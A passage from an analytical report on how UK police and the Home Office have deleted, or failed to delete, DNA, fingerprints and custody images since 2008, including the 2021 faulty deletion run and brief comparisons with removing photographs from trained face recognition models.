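The columns add up, and the first two groups of profiles total 1,136,000, the figure ministers had given in May. This checks only the arithmetic, because every number came from the same department.

The fingerprint total also counts people, whereas the DNA total counts profiles, and one person could have several. In 2008 the agency then running the database estimated that 13 to 14% of its records were duplicates, which arose when somebody gave different names at different arrests or when a laboratory upgraded an old profile. Duplicates can make any deletion incomplete, because software that removes one record may leave the same profile filed under another name. Staff worked on reducing duplicates between 2008 and 2012, and Skinner and Wienroth mention anecdotal reports that the mass deletion gave staff another chance to do so.

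The programme removed roughly a quarter of the individuals' profiles on the database. According to the first report by a Biometrics Commissioner, *Annual Report 2014* (MacGregor, 2014), about 12.5% of men and 3% of women in the United Kingdom still had a DNA profile or fingerprints on the national databases afterwards.

### The dispute over the laboratories' copies

All these figures describe the national databases. The laboratories that produced the profiles kept their own electronic results, and those results caused a public argument in 2011, while the bill was before Parliament. Laboratories held profiles in batches that mixed innocent and convicted people, so they could not just delete a whole batch.

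James Brokenshire, a Home Office minister, told a parliamentary committee that the laboratories would keep the unconvicted people's profiles in anonymised form, with the personal details removed. The government would treat this as fulfilling the promise to remove innocent people from the database. He added that the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, had agreed to this, according to Silicon UK's *Police DNA Database Will Retain 'Innocent' Profiles*.

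Critics replied that the stripped records still carried the barcodes that police and laboratories used to track each sample. Brokenshire accepted that tracing a person this way was "theoretically possible". He explained in a letter, reported in The Independent's *Home Office denies DNA database U-turn*, that a laboratory would have to send the barcode to the police force that had taken the sample and ask for the name. He argued that doing so would breach the Data Protection Act and that a court would not accept the result as evidence. The Home Office denied having changed its policy. It said police would have no access to innocent people's profiles and would commit a criminal offence by trying to gain access.

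Daniel Hamilton, director of the campaign group Big Brother Watch, called the plan a "disgraceful U-turn" and said destroying the samples was "a pointless gesture" if the computer records survived. The second claim is overstated, because a sample contains a whole genome and a profile only a few pairs of numbers. But the critics were right that the government was offering a legal barrier instead of the deletion it had promised. A barcode stops identifying anyone only when the police force has also destroyed its list of barcodes and names. The protection the minister described depended on people obeying the law, whether or not that list still existed.

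Parliament later settled the legal question in the government's favour by letting police keep a copy of a profile if the copy does not identify the person. By 2014 the laboratories had done extensive work to delete their electronic copies or "de-link" them, which means breaking the connection between a profile and the personal details. MacGregor saw no reason to suspect significant breaches. He noted that forces had no local DNA databases and would find it very difficult to get an unlawfully kept copy onto the national one.

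When the Forensic Science Service closed, the Home Office unit that ran the DNA database took over its large archive of original raw profiling results. In 2012-13 the unit supplied 332 of these results to laboratories working on complex cases. The Home Office described the archive and the mass deletion in the same annual report, but in its account of the deletion it did not say what happened to the raw results of people whose profiles had to be deleted.

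A laboratory could still find one person's numbers in a batch file and blank them out, but the supplier of a trained face model cannot find and remove the effect of one photograph.

### What showed that the deletion had happened

By contrast, when the government ended its identity card scheme about two years before the sample destruction began, it destroyed the register, which held the details of 15,000 people on about 500 hard disks and 100 backup tapes. Workers wiped the disks magnetically, then smashed, shredded and incinerated them. Damian Green, a Home Office minister, did some of the work in front of the press.

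Nobody held a similar public event for the DNA samples, although they came from millions of people. The register was easier to destroy in public because it filled a known set of disks and the government wanted to keep none of it. The samples were spread across company stores and police premises, and the unwanted profiles were mixed in with millions that police could lawfully keep. Even the public shredding showed only that those disks were destroyed, so viewers had to take the government's word that no other copy existed.

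The main evidence for the DNA programme was the ministers' own count of 7,753,000 destroyed samples. Alastair MacGregor, the Biometrics Commissioner, took office in March 2013, when the destruction was already well under way. He visited all three companies, one of them twice, inspected their destruction procedures, and reported "no reason to doubt the accuracy" of the count.

Besides the visits, MacGregor relied largely on the incentives to comply. Storing millions of samples was expensive. The official estimate was £900,000 a year to store a million samples, compared with a one-off £30,000 to destroy them. Neither the companies nor the police had a significant commercial reason to keep samples they should have destroyed, and doing so would have exposed the companies to legal action and damaged their reputations. MacGregor thought it "would perhaps be surprising" if anyone had deliberately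 chosen not to comply.

This is a reasonable argument against deliberate retention of samples. It is much weaker against carelessness, because a forgotten freezer may go unnoticed for years even though it costs money. It also does not apply to profiles, which cost almost nothing to store. Some insiders had doubted whether a record can ever fully disappear from systems that share data and make backups.

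The supplier of a trained model has the opposite incentive, because storing the parameters costs almost nothing, whereas retraining without the disputed photographs takes substantial computation. A regulator could not infer from cost alone that the supplier had complied.

MacGregor wanted firmer evidence, so he and the head of the Home Office's DNA database unit proposed that the United Kingdom Accreditation Service, which already audited the laboratories, check their past and present destruction of samples in detail. The Home Office agreed. Procedural difficulties ruled out the same arrangement for police forces, so he planned to check those himself. By the end of 2014 he had checked one force, Thames Valley Police, and found no sign of a breach.

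His report also shows where the destruction was incomplete. The Metropolitan Police hold a national archive of several million paper fingerprint sets, some from before 1908. Up to about 154,000 of these had no matching record on either the Police National Computer or IDENT1, and police probably had no right to keep them. Forces had three extra months, until 31 January 2014, to destroy paper copies, but the work on the archive was not finished by then either. The Home Office decided that staff would not search the archive by hand, but would check a set whenever a force asked for it and destroy it then if the law required. The Information Commissioner's Office endorsed this approach, although it leaves any set that no force requests in the archive.

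Police and laboratories could also keep new samples that might be needed as evidence. By August 2014 they were keeping about 19,200 samples on this ground, of which only about 1,260 came from people under arrest. Most of the rest came from volunteers, such as people police needed to rule out. Laboratories had kept volunteers' samples by default since August 2013, though the consent form stated that they would be destroyed at the end of the case. As a result, people who had never been suspected were more likely than people who had been arrested to have their whole genome in storage. MacGregor called this unsatisfactory, and the Home Office agreed to rewrite the form.

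### Scotland, Northern Ireland and the supervision from Strasbourg

Scotland did not need to destroy records on this scale, because the Strasbourg judges had found its rules for unconvicted people consistent with European standards. Scottish police may keep a DNA sample for as long as the profile, so the mass destruction of samples in England and Wales went further than the Scottish model the coalition had promised to copy. But Scottish police set limits on convicted people's records that English forces may keep indefinitely. They remove fingerprints and custody images after a non-custodial sentence once 20 years have passed and the person is at least 40. After a custodial sentence the thresholds are 30 years and the age of 70.

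Northern Ireland has not carried out the equivalent destruction. Ministers there never brought the 2013 law into force, and in September 2024 they introduced a replacement, the Justice Bill, with maximum retention periods of 75, 50 and 25 years depending on the offence, the person's age and the outcome. An Assembly committee was still examining the bill in December 2025, according to the UK Government's *Responding to human rights judgments*, and had until March 2026 to finish. Officials expected to need 18 to 24 months after the bill became law. On that timetable the rules could not start before late 2027, almost 19 years after the judgment. Regulations made in 2024 will preserve DNA and fingerprints collected in Northern Ireland before 31 October 2013 for investigations into the Troubles, even where the ordinary rules would require police to destroy them.

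The Committee of Ministers joined the S. and Marper case to Fergus Gaughran's in December 2022. It concluded that the three men needed nothing more, since police had destroyed their records, but it kept the general questions open. The UK Government's *Action Plan* (2024) maintained that the Government had done everything the S. and Marper judgment required in England and Wales and that Scotland had nothing to change.

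That left Northern Ireland and the convicted people whom the Gaughran judgment protects. The committee did not think England and Wales gave these people an adequate way to have indefinite retention reviewed. ACRO, the police's national criminal records office, was to run the reviews planned for mid-2025. In December 2025 the government reported that it had agreed the review criteria, but the Home Office and ACRO were still working out what resources the reviews would need.

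## The record of compliance on custody images since 2012

In June 2012 the High Court gave the Metropolitan Police some months to replace an unlawful policy on custody images. In November 2026 inspectors still found police forces holding photographs they should have deleted. Between those dates, the Home Office deleted 1.77 million DNA profiles in less than a year, and police acquired software that could search their photographs by face.

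### Face search before a retention policy

The ruling concerned one police force, but that force's policy followed national guidance, so the problem was national. The government responded by commissioning a review. Officials issued the terms of reference in March 2015, almost three years after the judgment, and asked for a report that spring. The Home Office published the *Review of the Use and Retention of Custody Images* in February 2017.

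From 28 March 2014, police could search custody images on the Police National Database by face. Until then, an officer generally needed a name or some other lead to find a particular photograph. Afterwards, any photograph in the gallery could appear in the results of any search, even if the person's case had ended years earlier.

Alastair MacGregor, the first Biometrics Commissioner, warned in his first annual report that "difficult legal, political and other problems may well quickly arise". He could do little more because his statutory role covered DNA and fingerprints, not custody images. In 2017 the Home Office was still considering whether to add them.

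By July 2016 the database held over 19 million custody images, and the software could search over 16 million of them. The Home Office and POST probably give such different totals today because one seems to count every stored image and the other only the searchable ones. More than 8,000 people had a licence to use the database, and about fifty agencies, including the Ministry of Defence, ran searches on it. Nine forces, including the Metropolitan Police, had not yet uploaded their images.

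### The 2017 review

The Home Office chose deletion on request. Someone who was not convicted could apply once the case was over, and the chief officer was expected to delete the photograph. The officer could refuse only if keeping it was necessary for a policing purpose and there was an exceptional reason, such as known links to organised crime. For a person photographed as a child, the reason had to be "highly exceptional". Convicted people could also apply, but only six or ten years after their conviction or release, and there was no presumption of deletion for adults convicted of recordable offences.

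Forces also had to review the photographs of people who never applied for deletion. The first review was due six "clear" years after the case ended, or ten if the alleged offence was sexual, violent or otherwise serious. At that review, police were normally supposed to delete an unconvicted person's photograph. The period restarted if the person came to police attention again as a suspect, for behaviour that could count as a risk factor.

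Owen Tarrant, the man wrongly suspected of stealing a coat in March 2026, can ask police to delete his photograph as soon as they drop the case, and he should succeed. If he doesn't know he can ask, police will first review the photograph six years later, in 2032. If they wrongly arrest him for another theft in 2030 and treat the allegation as a risk factor, the review moves to 2036. The guidance that the High Court had criticised also set a minimum retention period of six years.

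The Home Office considered copying the DNA rules and gave five reasons for not doing so:

- The law on photographs was quite distinct from the law on DNA and fingerprints.
- Photographs were generally less intrusive, because most people show their faces in public all the time.
- Police used photographs in other ways, such as briefings and identity parades.
- A photograph becomes less useful as the person ages.
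- Every force would have to sort through its images by hand, which would be slow and expensive.

These reasons vary in strength. The law differed, but Parliament could change it. A face is public, but a photograph in a searchable police gallery also links it to a name and an arrest. Photographs become less useful with age, which is a better argument for a short retention period than for a discretionary one. The different uses do matter, but they better explain why police want photographs of suspects and offenders than why they need photographs of people they have cleared.

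The cost of checking the photographs was a serious obstacle. The Home Office referred to a high estimate in its findings but did not give the figure. In 2011 it had assumed that tracing each DNA profile with no matching arrest record would cost about £8. At that price, checking 19 million photographs would cost about £150 million, though this is only a rough guide because a photograph with a name attached might take less time to trace.

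The review left it to police chiefs and the College of Policing, the professional body for officers, to carry out its recommendations. One was that each force should be able to say with confidence whether it held an image of a given person. Another was that future computer systems should bring in data from courts and prosecutors, so that forces could find and delete images more efficiently.

Paul Wiles, who succeeded MacGregor, also objected that forces did not review the photographs unless somebody asked. In March 2021 he called on Parliament to legislate explicitly on police use of biometric technologies.

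### The missing bulk deletion

Fraser Sampson took over from Wiles that month, in a post that now also covered surveillance cameras. His office inspected 17 forces over about two years. Wilding and Mureithi reported in *Police are unlawfully storing personal data of suspects after they’re cleared*, from documents they had obtained, that 11 of these forces did not review custody images and delete them where appropriate unless an individual asked. Many forces told the inspectors that deletion was largely manual and very time-consuming.

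Computer Weekly's *UK police continue to hold millions of custody images unlawfully* reports that in February 2023 Sampson told Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights how the Home Office explained its failure to remove the images. The Home Office maintained that the database had no function for deleting records in bulk. Sampson also said the High Court had ruled that the images must be deleted, but this overstates the judgment, which did not order police to destroy any photographs.

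Sampson did not accept the technical explanation as an excuse. "It really isn't good enough," he told Wilding and Mureithi. He complained that police records might include images of millions of people who had never been found guilty, and that "you can't even know how many there are".

Police need a list of which custody images to delete before they can delete them in bulk, and the lack of one is a deeper difficulty than the lack of a bulk deletion function. The Police National Database does not link custody images to individual crime records, and in 2017 most forces' custody systems had the same gap. Those systems generally had no connection to court or prosecution systems and did not separate convicted people from unconvicted ones. For DNA, the Police National Computer had supplied the list, because it held the outcomes of arrests.

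A software supplier removing unconvicted people from a face model's training set would need the same list to identify which photographs belong in the forget set.

Police could make records unsearchable without deleting them. In July 2021 inspectors found that the Metropolitan Police was unlawfully holding almost 300,000 fingerprint records from foreign agencies on a counter-terrorism database, because it had not done the checks that would have let it keep them. A spokesperson told Wilding and Mureithi that the force could not delete the records in bulk, so it immediately made them unsearchable and inaccessible and then deleted them by hand. The national face gallery could in principle work this way, because in 2016 the Police National Database already stored about three million photographs that the software did not search. But the force knew which fingerprint records it had to block, and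 nobody has an equivalent list for the photographs.

### How many photographs police hold unlawfully

Because the database does not record who was convicted, every figure for the number of images held unlawfully is an estimate. Lee Freeman, who led on records management for the National Police Chiefs' Council, wrote to chief constables in February 2022 about the potentially unlawful retention of an estimated 19 million images. That was roughly the whole collection, which includes images of many people with convictions, so the figure can only be the number of images that might be held unlawfully. A year later Sampson estimated that "probably several million" were held unlawfully. In a 2025 review Brian Plastow, the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner, put the number in the "hundreds of thousands".

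| Date | Quantity | Figure | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2016 | images on the database | over 19 million | Home Office |
| July 2016 | images searchable by face | over 16 million | Home Office |
| February 2022 | images in doubt (Freeman) | 19 million | Computer Weekly |
| February 2023 | images held unlawfully (Sampson) | "probably several million" | Computer Weekly |
| 2025 | images held unlawfully (Plastow) | "hundreds of thousands" | Computer Weekly |
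| December 2025 | images on the database | about 19 million | Home Office |
| 2026 | facial records | over 16.5 million | POST |

Sampson's figure implies that at least one in ten searchable photographs may be unlawful, while Plastow's implies at most about one in sixteen. Their accounts do not show how they reached these figures.

The total of 19 million is also odd, because it hardly changed in more than nine years. Police add several hundred thousand new people to the DNA database every year, so the number of photographs should have grown by millions. Forces may have deleted about as many photographs as they added, or officials may have been repeating an old count.

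When the Home Office proposed deletion on request, it did not give the number of people who asked police to delete a photograph or the number who succeeded. These numbers would show whether the scheme works, but press accounts of the commissioners' later reports don't give them either. Figures from Northern Ireland suggest that requests are rare, since people there made only 21 applications for deletion of DNA and fingerprints in about eleven months.

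Police chiefs and the Home Office started a national programme in October 2023 to make forces handle custody images consistently. The police chiefs' council promised "a robust management regime" that would comply with the law. Jo Farrell, the chief constable who led on data, told Wilding and Mureithi that the area was very complicated and that the law had changed repeatedly. The law on DNA and fingerprints had changed repeatedly, but the main legal development on custody images was still the 2012 judgment.

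A government bill would have abolished the commissioner's post, and Sampson left while it was before Parliament. Tony Eastaugh took over temporarily in December 2023 and resigned the following August. The annual report for the year to March 2024 found that forces were still keeping and using photographs of people they had arrested but never charged. Computer Weekly noted that Plastow's joint review in 2025 acknowledged the national programme but contained no information about its progress.

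### The police case for keeping the photographs

Police use custody images every day. Officers study them at briefings to learn whom to look for, witnesses pick suspects out of them, and custody staff use them to catch people giving false names. Sometimes a custody image is the only picture police have of a suspect. Face search has made these images more useful. A South Wales Police study found that identifying someone took about fourteen days without the software and typically minutes with it, according to the Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023).

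In one case from the 2017 review, police arrested a man for immigration offences and did not charge him, so they destroyed his DNA and fingerprints but kept his photograph. They later arrested him at a cannabis farm, where he gave a false name. His biometrics matched nothing, but a face search of the Police National Database found the old photograph, which revealed his real identity. A court sentenced him to six months in prison. If police had applied the DNA rules for people without convictions to his photograph, they would not have had it to search.

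The review's other examples are weaker evidence. In a rape case dating back 18 years, a witness identified the suspect from a custody image taken after an unrelated vehicle crime, and he received an 18-year sentence. The account does not mention whether he was convicted of the vehicle crime. In Durham, police found a man who had robbed a bookmaker's till through a photograph that Police Scotland had uploaded to the database a year earlier. Scottish police remove unconvicted people's photographs within six months of an investigation ending, so he had probably been convicted or was still awaiting the outcome of a case.

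In 2008 the Strasbourg judges found that the government's DNA figures did not show how many solved cases depended on the records of people who were never convicted. Nobody has published that number for face search either.

The overall yield is also lower than the cases suggest. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 4,006 searches of the Police National Database and a national database of child abuse images, which produced 81 positive matches or leads, about 2%. The reviewers still credited the technology with helping somewhat with results and staff wellbeing in online child abuse investigations. A low rate may be acceptable when a search takes minutes and the crime is serious, but police ran about fifty searches for each match or lead, and every search compared the probe with the whole gallery, including innocent people.

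### Which causes the record supports

Parliament gave police detailed rules and a start date for DNA and fingerprints but not for photographs. That is the most obvious explanation for the laxer practice in England and Wales, but Scotland had no statute on custody images in 2017 either, and the Home Office described a much stricter practice there. Scottish police upload a photograph to their national criminal history system only after they have charged the person. If no conviction follows, they delete it from that system and from the Police National Database within six months. Local systems keep their copies for six or twelve years, but a national search can't reach them. The Home Office's account covers the rules and not whether police followed them, but it shows that a force can adopt a deadline without waiting for Parliament.

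Scotland could do this because the system that stored the photograph also recorded the outcome of the case. Missing outcome data is therefore the best explanation for why English and Welsh forces could not clear the photographs they already held, but it does not explain why the gap lasted. Athena, a custody system that seven English forces used in 2017, could already delete images after a set time if a force switched the function on. The other forces had more than a decade to buy or build something similar.

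Police forces had little reason to hurry to delete custody images. The High Court set no deadline, and the 2017 review told forces to catch up on overdue reviews "as soon as is reasonably practicable". Police may not use DNA or fingerprints that they should have destroyed, but no equivalent ban covers photographs, so a force that keeps one too long loses nothing and may gain a lead. A force that wants to comply has to pay staff to look for images that its own detectives would rather keep. Responsibility is also divided, because each force must delete the images it uploads while the Home Office controls the shared database and what it can do.

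Police also value the photographs for face search. In 2025, while the national programme was supposed to be fixing retention, the police inspectorate urged forces to use face search more (Biometric Update, *UK police urged to increase use of FRT*). Police had run more than 250,000 such searches in 2024.

Many European Union countries shared the Home Office's preference for deletion on request. An unpublished 2015 survey by the police's criminal records office found that they delete a photograph only if the person asks. In ten of them, including Belgium, the Netherlands and Spain, the person could ask as soon as the case ended, while in Finland and Malta they had to wait a year. France kept custody photographs for 25 years unless the person applied and a prosecutor agreed to deletion. The survey covers only the rules, so it doesn't show whether these countries met their duties any faster.

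### Audits and plans in 2025 and 2026

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can enforce data protection law against police, but it began auditing their use of facial recognition only in 2025, nine years after the Metropolitan Police first used it on live cameras. The first audit covered the South Wales and Gwent forces. The ICO found a high level of assurance that both complied with the law, though they had to document their retention periods accurately and consistently, according to Biometric Update's *ICO encouraged by UK police facial recognition compliance with data protection law*. It also concluded that the forces could show the "lawful provenance" of the images on their watchlists, the sets of faces that live cameras look for. Computer Weekly asked what stopped unlawfully held custody images from getting onto a watchlist and received no answer.

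More audits followed, including one of retrospective search at Leicestershire Police, described in the ICO's *Why data protection lies at the heart of responsible police use* (2026). In August 2026 the ICO published the combined results of five audits, with 107 recommendations. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reported that police had to make sure images for retrospective search came from appropriate sources and were not kept longer than necessary. Forces complied better on live facial recognition than on retrospective search, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts*. The old photographs may be part of the reason, because a force chooses a watchlist for each live operation, whereas a retrospective search runs against whatever images forces have accumulated.

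The police inspectorate reported in November 2026. The Home Office had requested the inspection because of racial bias in the search software, according to its *Summary* of the Cognitec test. Although retention was not the original concern, inspectors found forces holding custody images that they should have deleted, according to *Facial recognition technology* (2026) by CaraComp, a company that sells face comparison software. They counted 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, of which 74% returned at least one possible match. This share is far above the 2% of useful results in Scotland because a possible match is only a face that the software ranks as similar.

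The inspectors also found that police did not always record their use of the software. If an investigation began with a photograph that police had no right to hold, the file may contain no record of it. At the current rate, police would run about 1.7 million searches before the first scheduled review of Tarrant's photograph in 2032.

The Home Office's *New legal framework for law enforcement use of biometrics, facial recognition* (2026), published on 4 November 2026, responds to a consultation that closed in February. The government intends to legislate for police use of biometrics and facial recognition, with specific powers and obligations for the bodies that use them. A new independent regulator would take over the existing oversight roles and have powers to monitor compliance and enforce standards. These changes would provide a statute and probably a sanction for non-compliance. The introduction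 to the response does not mention custody images, retention periods or the link between images and case outcomes. Even a regulator with strong powers could order a force to delete photographs it holds unlawfully and then find that the force cannot identify them.

The Home Office will have to decide earlier because it is changing its search software from Cognitec to IDEMIA and has to compute new templates from the stored photographs. It could leave out every photograph for which a force cannot show a conviction or another lawful reason, or it could process the whole collection again.

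## Records deleted by mistake or left past their deadline

The Police National Computer automatically triggers the deletion of DNA profiles and fingerprints, but not custody images, by sending delete messages to the national DNA and fingerprint databases. On Saturday 9 January 2021, it sent these messages about the wrong people.

### The faulty deletion run of January 2021

The policing minister, Malthouse (2021), told Parliament in *2021 Statement on Data Loss at the Home Office* that the Police National Computer held about 13 million records and that software regularly removed those police no longer had a right to keep. Following a 2003 law and a 2007 formal request, the Home Office was changing how this routine, known as weeding, handled cases that had ended with no further action. Staff began the work in February 2019, installed the code a year later and first ran it in November 2020,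 which scheduled records for deletion in January 2021.

A single error in the code wrongly deleted records of 112,697 people from the Police National Computer, along with 26,329 DNA records and 195 full sets of fingerprints, according to the official review (Hogan-Howe, McKinnon and Paton, 2021, *Independent Review Summary of Lessons Learned Report*). Most of these people lost only part of their entry, but 15,089 lost all of it. Nearly all the deleted records dated from before 2011, according to PoliticsHome's *Home Office Admits 112,000 People Have Had Part Of Their Police Records*.

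Staff on the DNA and fingerprint databases noticed that something was wrong. The Home Office mistakenly gave the all-clear after the first alert. Malthouse told Parliament that engineers stopped the automated deletions on Sunday evening, but the review panel found that the team running the Police National Computer did not fully understand what had happened until Monday. The panel could not tell when anyone would have noticed the problem without the DNA and fingerprint teams.

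Malthouse later told Parliament that the run had deleted no records of convictions. But an opposition MP had already quoted a letter from the police lead for the system, which described some of the deleted DNA records as "marked for indefinite retention following conviction of serious offences" (Parallel Parliament, *Police National Computer Debate*, 2021). Both statements could be true if the software deleted convicted people's DNA profiles but left their convictions on the Police National Computer.

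A correct deletion run removes every record that is due and no others. A record removed when it was not due is wrongly deleted, and a due record left in place is overdue. The January run made both errors, deleting some records that were not due and leaving some overdue. The review summary does not include the number of overdue records.

Checking the totals would not reveal every such failure, because a run that wrongly deleted 1,000 records and missed 1,000 that were due for deletion would still produce the expected total. Staff would have to compare the list of records due for deletion with the list of those deleted, ideally by running the code on a copy of the databases and checking every surviving record. Machine unlearning needs a similar check, because an update that removes one photograph's influence can also damage what a model learned from others. In the 2021 case, the Home Office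 had tested the new code inadequately and some parts of it not at all, and its tests did not properly cover the connected databases. The panel could not find the supporting documents.

### What the review recommended

The panel made 21 recommendations, and the Home Office and the police accepted all of them. A police-led group must approve every change before its release. If staff install code but do not run it at once, they must reassess its risks every four weeks. The faulty code had been installed for about nine months before it ran. One named person must document how the Police National Computer connects to other systems, so that engineers can foresee how a change will affect the DNA and fingerprint databases.

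The panel also asked the Home Office to investigate software that suspends itself when deletions pass a set limit. Figures in the Biometrics Commissioner's *Annual Report 2020* (Sampson, 2021) suggest that even a generous limit would have stopped the faulty run's DNA deletions. The Home Office deleted 127,794 profiles of individuals in 2019/20, or about 2,460 a week, and the faulty run removed more than ten times that weekly number in a day.

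A limit on deletions might not have protected the fingerprints. The records of 38,731 people were deleted from the fingerprint database in 2020, about 745 a week, so 195 wrongly deleted sets would not have stood out. But Sampson put the number of wrongly deleted fingerprint records at about 30,000, which any sensible limit would have caught. The panel counted only "full" sets, which may explain part of the difference between the two figures.

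The panel's findings on harm deserve more caution than its criticism of the software team. The panel reported in March 2021 that nobody appeared to have been harmed or to have escaped justice, but engineers were still restoring records and the panel wanted police to study the effects further. Two of its three members also held Home Office roles, one as an adviser and the other as a non-executive director.

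### Recovery, and the copies that made it possible

Engineers wrote code to list what the run had deleted, then sorted the list by police force and began to restore the records. Forces did not receive their lists until 7 February, four weeks after the run. Meanwhile, the Home Office put back-ups of the DNA data in a temporary location that police could use for matching. Officers who needed missing fingerprints could ask the original force for its paper copy. They could also check names on the Police National Database, which the fault had not affected.

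Engineers restored over 99% of the data on schedule, and staff re-entered the rest by hand. In *Monday 24th May 2021*, Malthouse (2021) announced that the engineers and staff had recovered all the data, and that ministers knew of no police operation that the loss had significantly harmed.

The deleted records could be restored only because copies still existed. Sampson wrote that this "calls into question how effective the 'deletion' processes really are", and he raised it with the Information Commissioner's Office. If police can restore a profile they deleted by mistake, they may also be able to restore one that the law required them to delete. Sampson accepted that there might be good reasons for back-ups but wanted the government to explain them to the public, who would expect deletion to be permanent.

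The Home Office could reduce the conflict by keeping back-ups for a short published period, barring ordinary searches of them, and then erasing them. The supplier of a face model has the same conflict. If it keeps the old parameters in case unlearning goes wrong, it also keeps the photograph's influence, which it was supposed to remove.

Correcting the wrongful deletions also meant that other records were kept past their deadlines for longer. The Home Office suspended all similar automated processes in January, so records that reached their deadlines during the suspension presumably were not deleted. In late May it was only about to start deleting the records that the faulty run had missed.

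### Missing case outcomes and outdated rules

Automatic deletion also depends on police entering the outcome of each case. In April 2017 a change in the law made police bail rare, and forces began releasing most suspects "under investigation", without the strict time limits and reporting that apply to bail. Wiles found that some of these cases stayed open for long periods. Many forces had been unable to update their computer systems, so the Police National Computer received no automatic notice when an investigation ended and never triggered the deletion. By autumn 2020 only some forces had solved the problem.

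An out-of-date retention rule can lead to mistaken deletion. In 2017 Parliament gave police a broader right to keep the biometrics of people convicted abroad. Sampson was surprised to learn in April 2021 that nobody had yet added this rule to the Police National Computer. The delay meant police risked losing biometrics they had a right to keep, even though the software was correctly applying the rules it had.

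### Fingerprints deleted to restart a scanner

In rare instances, Scottish custody staff bulk-deleted fingerprint records to get an unresponsive scanner working again, according to the Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint Assurance Review of the Acquisition, Retention, Use and Destruction of Fingerprints* (2026). The electronic scanners, called Livescan terminals, store each set of fingerprints locally until staff complete the paperwork and send it on. A terminal could stop responding when its local drive filled up. At one busy city custody centre, reviewers found 202 unfinished cases on the terminal when only three people were in the cells.

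Fingerprint examiners described being instructed by a prosecutor to examine someone's prints, then finding that custody staff had deleted them. Police Scotland had not authorised this, and the lawfully taken prints were permanently lost. The loss could harm a victim whose case stalls, or a suspect whom the prints would have cleared.

The reviewers could not measure the scale of the problem, although the terminals hold the information needed. A search called a deletion audit lists every manual deletion between two dates, with the time, the user, a reference number and the name of the person fingerprinted. But the inspectors who managed the custody centres did little or no fingerprint auditing. The list also does not separate authorised from unauthorised deletions, so an auditor has to compare it with the national fingerprint database.

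The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner recommended auditing deletions regularly and allowing only supervisors to delete records. Custody staff had no formal training programme, so colleagues could pass on bad habits, and the reviewers found no record of who had been trained. The audit log also creates a privacy problem, because it keeps the name of each person whose prints were deleted.

### Counter-terrorism biometrics, 2013 to 2016

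The Metropolitan Police run separate databases for counter-terrorism, where the Police National Computer cannot trigger deletions. Much of the newer material came from people officers examined at ports under the Terrorism Act 2000. Police may have to destroy it after only six months unless a chief officer makes a national security determination.

In each case, a forensic unit loaded the fingerprints and DNA profile and checked for convictions. An intelligence unit then collected information from the Security Service (MI5) and regional counter-terrorism units, and decided whether to ask a chief officer for a determination. Police had expected the whole process to take no more than four months.

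In his 2015 annual report, MacGregor estimated that the deadline had passed for at least 450 people before police finished this process. *Further Report by the Biometrics Commissioner on Issues Raised* (MacGregor, 2016) gives a figure of about 810 by 31 March 2016. His breakdown shows where each case was when its deadline passed.

| Where the case stood | People |
|---|---|
| Had not yet reached the intelligence unit | about 165 |
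| With the intelligence unit, which had been given a wrong expiry date and stopped work | about 110 |
| Waiting for the Security Service | 54 |
| Waiting for regional counter-terrorism units | 11 |
| With the intelligence unit, assessment unfinished | about 160 |
| Waiting for a chief officer's decision | 13 |
| Waiting for a superintendent to confirm that police would not seek a determination | about 300 |

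A software fault caused the wrong dates in the second row. The error in the last row did not harm investigations, because police had provisionally decided not to keep that material and no senior officer reversed the decision. But police would definitely have applied to keep the biometrics of at least 108 of the 810 people.

Police had missed their chance to keep these records lawfully and were now holding them unlawfully. They had removed almost none of the expired material from the databases before February 2016 and were still searching it. MacGregor found no deliberate policy of ignoring the law. The police had no proper system for checking whether they could still hold a record or for triggering its deletion, and they discovered the problem in December 2015 only because he kept asking for statistics.

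Staff made most of the expired records unsearchable in February 2016 and finished deleting them the next month, a job that could take two hours per case. MacGregor pressed staff to take care not to destroy anything they could lawfully keep. No match to the expired records had ever been reported, so the unlawful searches seem to have made no practical difference.

In April 2016 the police found about 1,800 older cases that they had overlooked because of a weak search function in the same software. About 700 of the people involved had never been convicted of a recordable offence. MacGregor had to correct his published figure for the number of people on the databases in October 2013 from 6,500 to 8,300. He had relied on police data, so he could not detect the cases that the police had missed.

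### Automatic expiry without a commissioner

The present system enforces its deadlines through software that sends biometrics for destruction when a determination expires, as the law requires. In 2024/25 the counter-terrorism databases held records of 14,505 people, about a fifth of them unconvicted, according to *Biometrics Commissioner's valedictory report* (Whitelaw, 2026).

Police may lawfully keep material while a determination waits for the Biometrics Commissioner's review. But the post was vacant from August 2024 until Francesca Whitelaw took it on 1 July 2025. The bill to abolish the role had lapsed when Parliament dissolved in May 2024. Counter-terrorism police identified a small number of determinations that would expire before a commissioner could review them or a chief officer could consider renewing them. The software would then have destroyed biometrics that police might have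 had good reason to keep.

The commissioner's staff, the Home Office and counter-terrorism police worked around the problem by returning these cases to the police forces concerned, so that a chief officer could decide whether continued retention was necessary and proportionate. This prevented automatic destruction, but it also meant that police could keep someone's biometrics for longer before anyone independent had examined the earlier decision. Whitelaw limited that risk by prioritising the renewed determinations when she took office.

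About 550 determinations were waiting when she arrived. By 30 October 2025 she had reviewed 136, approving 115, ordering deletion in four cases and challenging 17. The backlog still grew to 677, which implies that about 260 new cases arrived in four months, nearly twice as many as she reviewed. Slow software and time spent on security induction delayed her reviews.

Police also lost biometrics in 26 cases between January 2024 and March 2025. They classed three as high risk and ten as low risk, and were still reviewing the other 13. Such losses could mean missed matches, as police recorded 260 matches to material held under determinations in the same period. Staff had missed deadlines in some cases and misread the law in others. Another cause was a software error. After the commissioner's office challenged a retention period and police shortened it, the system held different dates for review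 and destruction, and the biometrics expired before anyone reviewed them. The police expect a recent upgrade to keep the two dates aligned.

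## Whether a duty to delete a record reaches a model trained on it

No British statute on police biometrics mentions models trained on police records. How much this matters depends on whether police photographs have gone into training sets. Police in Germany and Britain have used arrest photographs to test face recognition software, and researchers have trained models on American arrest photographs. No public document shows a British force or the Home Office supplying arrest photographs for training.

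### Tests on police photographs

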